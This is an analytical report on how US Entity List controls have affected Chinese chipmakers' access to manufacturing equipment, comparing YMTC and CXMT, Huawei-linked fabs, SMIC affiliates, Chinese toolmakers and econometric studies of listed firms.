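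The estimate is less reliable than the committee's figures, which came from the toolmakers. It was a forecast made with two months of the year left, and it depends on which companies count as Huawei's. But even if it is too high by half, the unlisted factories bought far more American tools than the listed ones.

### Lam Research's new customers

The Select Committee found a similar pattern in Lam Research's accounts. Its narrower count covers Lam's sales to firms already restricted at the time of sale, and its wider count adds sales to firms that were restricted later, by February 2025.

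From fiscal year 2023 to 2024, the narrower count fell from 29 to 7 per cent of Lam's revenue from China. The wider count rose from 39 to 59 per cent, or from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Dividing these dollar amounts by their percentages gives total Chinese revenue of about $4.4 billion in 2023 and $6.3 billion in 2024. The table breaks down those totals by type of customer.

| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
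|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | 29%, about $1.3 billion | 7%, about $0.4 billion |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | 10%, about $0.4 billion | 52%, about $3.3 billion |
| Never restricted in this period | 61%, about $2.7 billion | 41%, about $2.6 billion |
| **All** | **About $4.4 billion** | **About $6.3 billion** |

Lam's sales to restricted firms fell by roughly $0.9 billion, while its sales to firms that were restricted later rose by about $2.8 billion. Sales to other Chinese customers barely changed, so the firms restricted later account for all of the growth in Lam's Chinese business.

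The committee suggested that Lam "may have shifted" sales to new companies that were taking over the role of the restricted ones. It did not say that Lam did this deliberately or that the sales needed a licence. The figures cover all three US lists, not just the Entity List.

The group restricted later also includes CXMT, a large buyer, so an unknown part of the $3.3 billion may have been for CXMT's factories rather than those of Huawei's partners.

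The new customers also did not directly replace all the old ones. Patel and colleagues quote Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, as saying in 2024 that a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps Lam's largest, had been strong in 2022 but "went away in '23" after the controls. The description fits YMTC. Bettinger said almost none of the growth that followed came from Chinese NAND companies. Orders from a DRAM or logic factory could make up for Lam's lost sales to YMTC, but that factory could not supply the NAND that YMTC would have made with Lam's tools.

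Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison for Lam because it rarely needs a US licence to sell to a listed firm. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of its Chinese revenue from firms already restricted fell from 24.6 to 21.3 per cent, while the share from firms restricted later rose from 22.6 to 30 per cent. The combined share rose from 47.2 to 51.3 per cent. Some of Lam's shift would probably have happened without US controls, because new factories were placing big orders. But Lam's shift was far larger, which suggests that the restrictions cut its sales to existing customers without stopping it from equipping new ones.

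### SMIC's unlisted affiliates

SMIC's group also includes companies that BIS has not listed, and Applied Materials kept supplying some of them after BIS listed SMIC itself. A machine that an unlisted SMIC company buys lawfully could end up being used by a listed one.

Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that two SMIC factories are connected by a wafer bridge like the one in Representative McCaul's letter to BIS. One factory is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic. They wrote that the other is free to import tools that work for both old and new processes because it officially makes only older chips.

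McCaul had said that suppliers could get licences to equip the second building. If both accounts concern the same bridge, they differ on whether an American company needed a licence to equip that building.

Neither account proves that SMIC has sent advanced wafers between the two factories. Patel and colleagues asked readers whether they believed the factories shared nothing. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they inferred it from the layout. A company that owns neighbouring factories may have ordinary reasons to connect them, such as using spare capacity in either one when both make older chips.

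They found other pairs of listed and unlisted neighbours. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up that works with gallium nitride, a material used in power and radio chips, was building a factory across the street from PXW. A new Pengxinxu plant stood next to one of SMIC's. Moving an American machine across the road to PXW would require a licence, but BIS could enforce that rule only if it learned of the move.

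Five weeks after the report, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing to the Entity List for the same reasons as SMIC's research company in Shanghai. The bureau did not mention a wafer bridge, but it had a similar concern that an unlisted organisation could obtain American tools for a listed factory.

SMIC has kept expanding, which makes the list harder to maintain. It planned four 300-millimetre factories capable of making 28-nanometre chips, Jingcheng, Lingang, Shenzhen and Xiqing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*. Whether the listing covers a factory depends on which company owns the site and which one buys the tools. SMIC postponed volume production at Jingcheng by one or two quarters because "bottleneck equipment" was late. Tom's Hardware thought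 the missing machines might have been Chinese, so the delay isn't clear evidence that US controls were working.

### What changed after December 2024

BIS treated SiEn more strictly than Huawei's other two partners, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. It applied a presumption of denial to everything subject to the EAR that was going to SiEn, but kept case-by-case review for the other two for items outside a list of more sensitive equipment codes. That list includes the new codes 3B993 and 3B994, which cover many of the etching, deposition, cleaning, inspection and lithography tools that factories use for both older and advanced chips. Simpler tools, spare parts and supplies could still qualify for a licence. BIS expected the 140 additions to the Entity List to bring in about 200 more licence applications a year.

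All three companies also received footnote 5, as did PXW and Fujian Jinhua, which were already on the list. The footnote closed a gap left by listing alone. Patel and colleagues gave the example of an etching chamber that Lam could not export to China from the United States but could lawfully sell from its plant in Malaysia, even to a listed factory, provided that no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

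Japanese and Dutch companies remained largely exempt. In his 2025 testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that firms from allied countries still had staff on site at advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's and Huawei's.

SwaySure's progress since the listing looks slow. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware described its 28-nanometre DRAM line as still under construction, more than four and a half years after the company's founding. Patel and colleagues had described SwaySure in 2024 as a technical leader, citing a design for three-dimensional DRAM without the usual capacitors.

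Memory analyst Jim Handy told Network World's *Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry* in July 2026 that getting tools would be the biggest problem for Huawei and SwaySure because of US influence over the world's equipment makers. He guessed that they might ship their first products by 2028 and, if memory was still scarce then, win 2 to 5 per cent of the market by 2030. The article also cites a social media account's claim that a planned factory would process 140,000 wafers a month. That would be more than a quarter of Samsung's capacity, which seems implausible given that the line has yet to open.

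Handy's view suggests that the listing hurt SwaySure, but BIS should not be credited with the whole delay. A new DRAM maker needs a production process as well as machines, and Fujian Jinhua struggled without a process. SwaySure also had nearly three years to buy American tools before the listing, so it may own much of the equipment it needs and still be learning how to use it.

The factories could also get tools from SiCarrier, their sister company. The Select Committee expected them to use more of SiCarrier's machines over time and to help improve those machines by running them alongside the factories' existing foreign tools. SiCarrier went on the Entity List on the same day as its sister companies, so suppliers also need a license to sell it parts covered by US export rules. One of its subsidiaries has reportedly built a prototype DUV lithography machine, which SMIC was testing in 2025.

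### The Affiliates Rule

BIS designed the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to cover unlisted affiliates automatically, without having to find and list each new subsidiary. The rule's 50 per cent ownership threshold counts indirect stakes and combines those of different listed firms. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November, after about six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China.

Suppose a chipmaker is on the Entity List and a city investment fund is not. The table shows which of five other companies, none of them listed by name, the rule would cover.

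| Company | Owners | Does the listing extend to it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Listed chipmaker 60%, private investors 40% | Yes | The chipmaker owns more than half. |
| B | Company A 50%, city fund 50% | Yes | The rule already covers A, and A owns half of B. The chipmaker's indirect share is only 30%. |
| C | Listed chipmaker 30%, another listed firm 20%, private investors 50% | Yes | The two listed firms' shares add up to 50%. |
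| D | Listed chipmaker 49%, city fund 51% | No | The chipmaker is one percentage point short, even if it runs the factory. |
| E | City fund 100%; the fund also owns the listed chipmaker | No | A listing passes down to companies that the chipmaker owns, and does not spread to its owner or its sister companies. |

Company E has the same structure as the Shenzhen factories. PXW was on the list from 2022, but it did not own SwaySure or Pengxinxu, so the Affiliates Rule would not have covered them. If the city owned them, Huawei's listing would not have brought them under the rule either. The rule is much better suited to SMIC, because it would extend the restrictions to any factory company in which listed SMIC companies held at least half.

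The Select Committee wants a listing to cover any affiliate of a listed chip factory, even if the factory owns less than 50 per cent of it. This would cover company D and perhaps company E, depending on how broadly BIS defined "affiliate". But suppliers can look up a shareholding more easily than they can judge who controls a company, so a broader rule would leave more honest sellers unsure whether they needed a licence. The committee concedes that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal corporate link. Patel and colleagues propose treating all Chinese chip factories as interchangeable, and McGuire argues that listings cannot keep pace with China's construction and complex company structures. Both positions lead towards country-wide controls, which would also harm ordinary chip factories.

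The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The new date is about four weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will come back into force in January. BIS also said it would consider public comments in later rulemaking, so the 50 per cent test could still change.

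### The halt in new listings

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to name each affiliate it wants to restrict. Of the 32 entries it added in September 2025, 23 were in China, including the two brokers that had bought tools for SMIC (The Express Tribune, *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East*, 2025). After October, it added no one for more than a year.

*US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, a June 2026 Reuters report in Republic World, reported that the committee responsible for the Entity List had approved more than 100 additions in 2025 that the Commerce Department never published. At least 75 were Chinese organisations involved in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The approved additions included CXMT and the AI company DeepSeek.

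Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the lack of new listings but said it used many enforcement tools every day. Some of these tools, such as is-informed letters, are private, so the lack of new listings does not prove that every company on the unpublished list could buy freely.

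Approval to add a company to the Entity List has no legal force until BIS publishes it. Until then, an American toolmaker could keep shipping node-agnostic tools to a chip company approved for listing without a licence, as long as no other rule applied. Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS told Reuters that the gap in new listings was the longest in more than a decade and was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. He compared the list to whack-a-mole because it needs constant additions.

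BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in late November 2026, with seven in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that all seven were linked to Megaspeed, a cloud company that US authorities had been investigating since 2024 over whether it diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule it had used for earlier listings of this kind, so the companies may still be able to buy some foreign-made hardware. None of the seven was a Chinese chipmaker or toolmaker, and BIS had still not published the approved listing of CXMT.

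## YMTC and CXMT: one memory maker listed, the other not

YMTC and CXMT are China's two largest memory makers. BIS put YMTC, which makes NAND flash, on the Entity List in December 2022, but had still not listed CXMT, which makes DRAM, as of early December 2026. Both companies date from 2016, are partly owned by state funds, and have grown quickly since 2024. Comparing them can help show what a listing does, but their legal positions differ less than the listing alone suggests, because US rules on advanced chip factories have applied to both since October 2022.

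### The ban on American service

The October 2022 rules require a licence for any item subject to the EAR that will help a Chinese factory make advanced memory. YMTC was already past the rules' 128-layer threshold for NAND. Most Chinese companies that make advanced chips are also on the Entity List, and the House Select Committee on the CCP calls CXMT the one major exception.

The rules also bar US persons from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, including by servicing machines a factory already owns. "US persons" covers American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so Lam Research could not avoid the ban by sending a Chinese engineer. As BIS first wrote it, the ban also stopped Americans from working on Dutch or Japanese tools in such factories.

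American toolmakers, including KLA and Lam, began pulling staff out of YMTC in October 2022, two months before BIS listed the company. The engineers would have had to stop work even without the listing.

The December listing went further than the factory rules, which depend on what a plant makes. It covers every item subject to the EAR for the whole company, including any line that makes simpler chips. BIS feared that YMTC would divert American technology to Huawei and the surveillance equipment maker Hikvision, according to TRT World's *US blacklists China's major chipmakers in latest crackdown*. On the same day, BIS cut 21 Chinese AI chip companies off from technology made anywhere in the world with US equipment. It did not apply this restriction to YMTC, which could still buy many Japanese and Dutch machines.

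### YMTC's setback and recovery

YMTC was near the front of its industry when the controls arrived. It began mass production of 64-layer chips in 2019 and released a 232-layer product in 2022, according to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). YMTC builds the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers and bonds the two, a design it calls Xtacking. Apple had tested its chips and was considering it as a third supplier of flash for the iPhone.

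The Apple deal fell through in 2022, which The Korea Herald's *China's YMTC closes in on NAND leaders as Korea moves upmarket* attributes to US export controls. Those controls restrict sales to YMTC, not purchases from it, so political risk presumably also mattered to Apple. If YMTC was the large NAND customer that Lam lost in 2023, its equipment orders shrank too.

Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO* reports that YMTC lost 19.2 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) in 2023 on revenue of 18.7 billion. Memory makers everywhere were losing money that year, at the bottom of an industry slump, so the loss is poor evidence of what being on the Entity List cost YMTC. Its owners probably helped it keep building. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, holds about 23 per cent of the company.

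YMTC kept building after it was added to the Entity List. Between the start of 2023 and March 2026, it paid 96.4 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) for factories, equipment and other long-term assets, according to *长存控股闯关IPO* (周, 2026), an article on the company's share prospectus. The total includes buildings, but machines are normally the largest cost of a chip factory, so YMTC must have bought many of them.

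Production figures from the research firm Omdia, quoted in The Korea Herald, fit this. YMTC processed 1.29 million wafers in 2024 and 1.77 million in 2025, a rise of 37 per cent, and Omdia expected close to 2 million in 2026. Growth slowed in 2026 because the two existing factories in Wuhan were full. A third factory, begun in September 2025, was due to start mass production in the second half of 2026 instead of 2027. It should reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 段 in *美國制裁沒擋住！長江存儲啟動IPO拚逆襲*, and YMTC plans two more factories after it.

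YMTC's share of the world NAND market rose from 8 to 13 per cent in the year to early 2026, according to TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026). In the second quarter it shipped 14 per cent of the world's NAND by storage capacity, narrowly passing Japan's Kioxia to become the third-largest supplier. It ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells mostly cheaper consumer products, as Anews' *Chinese chip firm YMTC enters global top 3 in data-storage chip shipments* (2026) explains.

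YMTC's profits are a poor guide to its access to equipment. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47 billion, but its average NAND price was 173 per cent higher than in 2025. A shortage caused by AI data centres explains most of the price increase. Shipments, which grew by 22 per cent in the year to the second quarter, give a better idea of how much its factories had expanded.

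#### Did the controls slow its technology?

YMTC went from 64 layers to 232 in three years. Its best chips in 2026 have 267 layers, according to the research firm Counterpoint, or 294, according to The Korea Herald. Both may be counts of the same generation, with and without layers that store no data. Even by the higher count, YMTC added only 62 layers in about four years. It no longer leads, since SK Hynix is mass-producing 321-layer chips, but it is roughly level with Samsung at 286.

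虎嗅网 argues that the controls interrupted YMTC's technical progress, its expansion and its move into more profitable markets. The layer counts support the claim about technical progress, but they don't show which control was responsible. 虎嗅网 mistakenly attributes the restriction on tools for making chips with 128 or more layers to the Entity List, when it came from the October rules.

YMTC has not fully recovered, and its next goal looks too ambitious. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* reports that YMTC wants to overtake Samsung by the end of 2027. Its third factory would add about 600,000 wafers a year to its current 2 million or so, while Samsung processes 4.7 million a year.

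### CXMT without a listing

CXMT began as a project of the city of Hefei after a state-backed Chinese bid for Micron failed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Chinese Company Taking On the World’s Memory-Chip Giants*. BIS had still not published CXMT's approved addition to the Entity List when Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 November 2026 to deny the company access to American technology (Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026)).

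The Pentagon has had CXMT on its 1260H list since January 2025. Both CXMT and YMTC were missing from a version the Pentagon briefly posted in February 2026 but returned in June, according to UNN's *China’s CXMT is suing the Pentagon over its inclusion on the “blacklist”*. Zhang and Tao (2026) reported in *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect business interests* that CXMT sued in August, saying it makes chips only for commercial and civilian use. The company also said the designation would not affect its daily operations.

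Between 2022 and 2024, CXMT was among the top 30 Chinese customers of four of the five toolmakers, and a sister company in Beijing, Changxin Jidian, was among the top 30 of all five. The House Select Committee on the CCP does not say how much either company spent. It says the two, whose ultimate parent is Changxin Technology Group, support each other's work in ways that frustrate US controls.

American suppliers needed a licence to equip any CXMT line that made advanced DRAM, but they could supply older lines without one. BIS's test for advanced DRAM was looser until December 2024, so the factory rules may not have covered some fairly modern production.

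CXMT has also bought refurbished, older lithography machines from ASML, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 世界新聞網's *彭博：長鑫存儲打造一條龍供應鏈 產能能翻倍 還避免美國威脅*. Bloomberg's sources described this as a way round US export controls. The purchases may have been lawful, since the Dutch government allows ASML to sell many older machines in China. The same sources said CXMT planned to increase output by 30 per cent in 2026, to more than 300,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 230,000. By comparison, Samsung makes an estimated 700,000 a month.

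CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 per cent a year later, according to Counterpoint figures cited by 고 in *美 공화당 중진 "中 창신메모리 제재해야"…삼성·SK하이닉스 경쟁사에 칼 겨누나*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 150 billion yuan ($22 billion), almost ten times as high as a year earlier. As with YMTC, the shortage accounts for much of this growth.

CXMT mass-produces DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, and LPDDR5X, a low-power kind used in phones (鉅亨網's *長鑫科技上市申請獲得通過 市值有望衝上2.3兆元人民幣*). It is much further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It hoped to start making HBM3E by the end of 2026, when its three larger rivals had already moved on to HBM4. 고 reports that Reuters put CXMT's HBM yield at only 20 to 30 per cent. Cotton took the low yield as a sign that CXMT lacks advanced equipment. That may be part of the reason, but any company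 learning to stack DRAM chips can expect to waste many at first.

### What the comparison can show

| | YMTC (listed) | CXMT (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 factory rules and service ban | Apply | Apply |
| Toolmakers with the firm among their top 30 Chinese customers, 2022 to 2024 | Five | Four (five for its sister company) |
| World market share | 8% to 13% in the year to early 2026 | 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 |
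| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 47.0 billion yuan | 50.8 billion yuan |
| Newest products | Roughly level with Samsung in layers, behind SK Hynix | DDR5 in mass production, a generation behind in high-bandwidth memory |

YMTC grew into one of the world's largest flash memory makers despite being listed. Unlike Fujian Jinhua, it already had working production lines, its own design and its own engineers when BIS listed it.

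It is much harder to say how well YMTC would have done without the listing. CXMT is a poor guide, partly because it makes DRAM while YMTC makes NAND. NAND makers gain capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a lot of etching and deposition, while DRAM makers have to print finer patterns. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor at Sangmyung University, told The Korea Herald that NAND therefore depends less on the newest lithography, so the Dutch ban on EUV machines should hurt CXMT more than YMTC, regardless of the listing. But Lam and Applied Materials are strongest in etching and deposition, so losing American suppliers should hurt a NAND maker more. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects.

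CXMT also started further behind, and firms usually progress faster when they are catching up. South Korean prosecutors allege that former Samsung employees supplied it with trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times. If CXMT obtained a working process that way, it would have progressed faster than its tool purchases alone would suggest.

By mid-2025 at the latest, the Commerce Department was considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, Republic World reported. CXMT therefore had good reason to order machines early and line up other suppliers, and although it hasn't been listed, some of its buying may have been in preparation for a listing.

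The customer counts in the table are also weak evidence, because they combine three years, and YMTC could buy most tools freely for much of 2022, the first of them. It might appear on the American toolmakers' customer lists largely because of its orders that year.

Lam's accounts are more informative. After losing its big NAND customer in 2023, Lam sold far more to firms that the US restricted later, including CXMT. The October 2022 rules applied to both memory makers, so they alone cannot explain why YMTC apparently stopped buying. The listing is the obvious candidate, but it is also possible that more of CXMT's lines fell below the old threshold for advanced DRAM. On balance, the listing probably kept YMTC from buying American tools that an unlisted firm in its position could have bought, but it did not prevent $14 billion of investment.

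### If BIS listed CXMT

Listing CXMT would extend the licence requirement to all its plants, whatever they made, but not to its sister company Changxin Jidian, even under the suspended Affiliates Rule. BIS could address this by listing the parent, Changxin Technology. CXMT is its wholly owned subsidiary, according to 周, so once the rule was back in force, the parent's listing would automatically cover CXMT and any other company in which the parent held at least half.

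If CXMT were listed, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply it within Dutch and Japanese rules, as they do other listed firms. The immediate loss would therefore be American tools, parts and software, and CXMT has had well over a year to prepare for it.

A listing might also put off customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Apple was considering CXMT memory for iPhones and Macs because of the shortage. A listing might not be decisive, though. According to a Reuters report cited in The Korea Herald, Apple is also reconsidering flash from YMTC, which has been on the list for four years.

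### Chinese-made tools

Neither firm relies only on foreign suppliers. 段 reports that YMTC has been buying more from Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, which makes etching and deposition equipment. Etching and deposition are the steps that matter most for NAND, and Chinese companies have made most of their gains outside lithography. But they have not fully replaced foreign suppliers. YMTC's prospectus still lists the risk that a change in trade policy could disrupt its purchases of key machines and spare parts, ranking it third after the need for heavy investment and the danger of falling prices.

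Chinese toolmakers had 6 per cent of their home market in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Bernstein estimates their share at more than a quarter in 2026, though the two sources may define the market differently. Their worldwide share in 2023 was only 3.2 per cent. The Chinese market was growing fast, and the five foreign toolmakers' sales there also rose. Up to 2024, chipmakers had mostly installed Chinese tools alongside foreign ones rather than in place of them.

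SiCarrier, the Shenzhen toolmaker that shares an owner with several of Huawei's partner factories, wants to cover nearly the whole process. The committee lists four connected companies:

- Xinkailai appears to make many kinds of tool, particularly for etching.
- Yuliangsheng works on lithography and has reportedly built the DUV prototype that SMIC was testing.
- ZETOP makes advanced optical machinery, which lithography tools need.
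- Cornerstone makes chemicals such as photoresists, and started production in China in 2022.

Chinese toolmakers are particularly weak in optics. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors only from Zeiss and has told investors that it could not carry on for long without that supply. Chinese toolmakers have no supplier of that quality and have turned to less efficient designs.

#### Cutting off the toolmakers' parts

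BIS has also listed Chinese toolmakers to try to slow them down. It added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, then China's only lithography company, on the same day as YMTC, and SiCarrier and other toolmakers followed in December 2024. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed toolmaker any valve, pump or chip that falls under US rules. A shortage of these parts could eventually limit how many machines YMTC can buy in China, in which case listing its suppliers would hurt YMTC more than its own listing.

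There is little sign of that so far. Bernstein's figure for 2026, after the listings, is the highest yet. The restrictions on parts are also far from complete. Ten months after the December 2024 listings, the House Select Committee on the CCP was still asking for controls on important components going to China as a whole, which would hardly be necessary if the listings had cut off the supply.

SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary, which values that business at about $11 billion. The committee says the Chinese state directs investors to support the company, so the valuation is weaker evidence than usual that investors were not worried about parts.

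### Does a listing speed up substitution?

Chipmakers are usually reluctant to try a new toolmaker's machines on a working line. According to 虎嗅网, US controls led YMTC to overcome that reluctance, work closely with Chinese toolmakers and let them prove their equipment in mass production. It also says Samsung and SK Hynix have since started testing Chinese tools, under pressure from YMTC's expansion. If so, the listing may have helped Chinese toolmakers win customers beyond YMTC, the company BIS was trying to restrain. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Zhang and Tao in the state-run Global Times, argues more broadly in relation to CXMT that outside pressure strengthens confidence in Chinese chips and forces breakthroughs.

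The House Select Committee on the CCP disagrees. It says that Beijing's drive for home-made tools predates the controls and that the Big Fund has raised about $100 billion since 2014. In the committee's view, Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use, so further restrictions would not speed them up.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The committee is probably right that the government's ambition and funding do not depend on the Entity List. But YMTC could no longer simply order from Lam, at least for its advanced lines, so it is plausible that it began working more closely with local suppliers.

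CXMT, which has not been listed, has also been building a network of Chinese suppliers to protect itself from US controls, according to the Bloomberg report. Substitution may therefore have happened without any listings, or the threat of a listing could be enough to cause it. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market does not show whether the listings caused substitution either. It more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, then rose by roughly another 80 per cent by 2026, so it was already growing quickly before most of the listings and has not obviously accelerated since.

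## What studies of many listed firms find

YMTC and CXMT differ in many ways besides the Entity List, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a listing. Economists have instead compared dozens or hundreds of listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. They find that listed firms lose American suppliers and gain Chinese ones, and that the average listed firm shrinks but stays solvent. These studies offer useful but indirect evidence about access to tools, because none of them isolates equipment purchases by listed chipmakers. No other public study appears to do so either.

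### How the comparison works

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much listed firms changed after they were listed and subtract the change at similar unlisted firms over the same period.

In an invented example, chipmakers A and B each buy $100 million of tools in 2021. BIS lists A but not B in 2022. In 2023, A buys $120 million of tools and B buys $150 million.

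Effect of the listing = (120 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −$30 million

Firm A bought more tools than before, but $30 million less than it would have bought without the listing. Similarly, SMIC's growth since 2020 does not prove that its listing had no effect.

The calculation is right only if A would have grown by $50 million, as B did, without the listing. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can choose comparison firms of similar size in the same industry and check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the listings.

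### Suppliers lost and gained

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, uses a commercial database of supplier relationships drawn from company filings, press releases and news reports. The researchers could link 92 of 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists to American suppliers.

After being listed, Chinese firms ended 70 to 76 per cent more relationships with American suppliers than comparison firms did, and started 49 to 60 per cent more with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose by 14 to 17 per cent, relative to similar companies, at firms in allied economies such as Japan and the European Union that already supplied a listed firm.

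Investors seem to expect this kind of substitution. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that in the days around a listing's announcement, shares in the listed firm's Chinese suppliers gained about 3.5 per cent relative to the market, while shares in its American suppliers lost about 2.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that listed firms look for new suppliers and find them, but weaker evidence that they replace what they lost, because a count of relationships treats a supplier of screws the same as a supplier of etching machines. Some relationships may also have continued under licence after the companies stopped publicising them. The revenue figure covers all of a foreign supplier's sales, not just those to the listed firm. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example of a substitute supplier, although its lithography machines have no American equivalent.

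American suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any of the lists. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than similar exporters did, and started about 40 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients imply about 40.) The researchers suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. Lam Research instead sold far more to Chinese firms that the United States had not yet restricted, so toolmakers may behave differently from the average American exporter.

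### Revenue falls, but fixed assets do not

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List and found enough financial data for 149 firms.

On average, a listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its total assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, though the five-year figure depends on firms that BIS listed before 2020. Listed firms' ability to cover their debts did not change significantly.

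The researchers found no statistically significant effect on tangible fixed assets, which include machines and buildings. This result is the most relevant to equipment, but it appears only in a footnote. In a separate analysis by industry, they found no significant change in total assets among electronics and computer firms, although revenue in those industries fell especially fast.

This could mean that listed firms kept buying machines, but there are other explanations. A machine stays in a company's accounts for years, so a halt in buying would show up slowly. The accounts also do not distinguish American tools from Chinese ones. And with only 149 firms of very different sizes, the study could easily miss a moderate decline.

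The fall in revenue does not measure access to equipment either. Albertson and colleagues offer three possible reasons for it: products got worse without American components, customers avoided a firm that had become risky, or the firm could not make enough to fill its orders. A shortage of tools could contribute to worse products or unfilled orders, but not to customers avoiding a risky firm.

The average firm in this sample was much smaller than the large chipmakers, with annual revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before its listing. SMIC's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was about 30 times that. The study also includes only firms with three years of data after their listing, so it leaves out firms that closed soon afterwards and the Huawei partner factories that BIS listed in December 2024.

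### Research and patents

Studies disagree on whether listing raises or lowers a firm's innovation. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compared 182 listed firms with unlisted firms that had similar patenting records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This suggests that listing hurt firms mainly by cutting them off from research partners rather than from machines, although the study did not measure equipment.

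Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that being added to the Entity List significantly raised both patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending. They studied similar companies from 2015 to 2022, but matched each listed firm to an unlisted one with similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and subsidies. Listed firms' total assets fell by about 6 per cent, so research spending could look larger as a share of assets without having grown. This may explain some of the positive findings about research, though it does not explain a rise in patents. The fall in assets is uncertain because it disappeared when they tried another method.

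Unlike most studies, Hayakawa and Yang also separated firms by licence review policy. Firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories, probably because they feared stricter rules. Firms under a presumption of denial received more government subsidies instead. A chipmaker could use extra subsidies to buy Japanese or Chinese tools in place of American ones.

Stock-market samples leave out most of the Entity List. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* counted 670 Chinese entities on the list, but only 46 were companies with shares on the mainland exchanges. YMTC did not apply to list its shares there until 2026, so it is missing from all studies that use this kind of data.

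### Why chip tools are a hard case

Even a researcher with complete records of tool purchases would struggle to isolate the effect of a listing. The table uses the invented chipmakers again and adds one complication at a time. The listing's true cost to chipmaker A is $30 million in every row, but the method gives a different estimate each time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Complication | A's purchases, 2021 to 2023 | B's purchases, 2021 to 2023 | Estimated effect |
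|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 120 | 100 to 150 | −30 |
| A was expanding faster than B and would have bought 170 without the listing | 100 to 140 | 100 to 150 | −10 |
| A expected the listing and bought 20 of its tools early | 120 to 100 | 100 to 150 | −70 |
| New country-wide controls cost A another 15 but do not affect B | 100 to 105 | 100 to 150 | −45 |
| An unlisted affiliate buys 20 of A's tools | 100 to 100 | 100 to 150 | −50 |
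| American sellers become wary of B too, which costs it 15 | 100 to 120 | 100 to 135 | −15 |

BIS tends to list firms that are becoming more capable. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed. Without the listing, such firms would probably have bought more tools than their peers, so comparing them with those peers makes a listing look less harmful than it was. Matching helps only with characteristics that appear in the data, which usually do not include a company's plans for its next factory. A listing can also look more harmful than it was if it comes just as a firm finishes equipping a factory, because the firm's orders would have dropped anyway.

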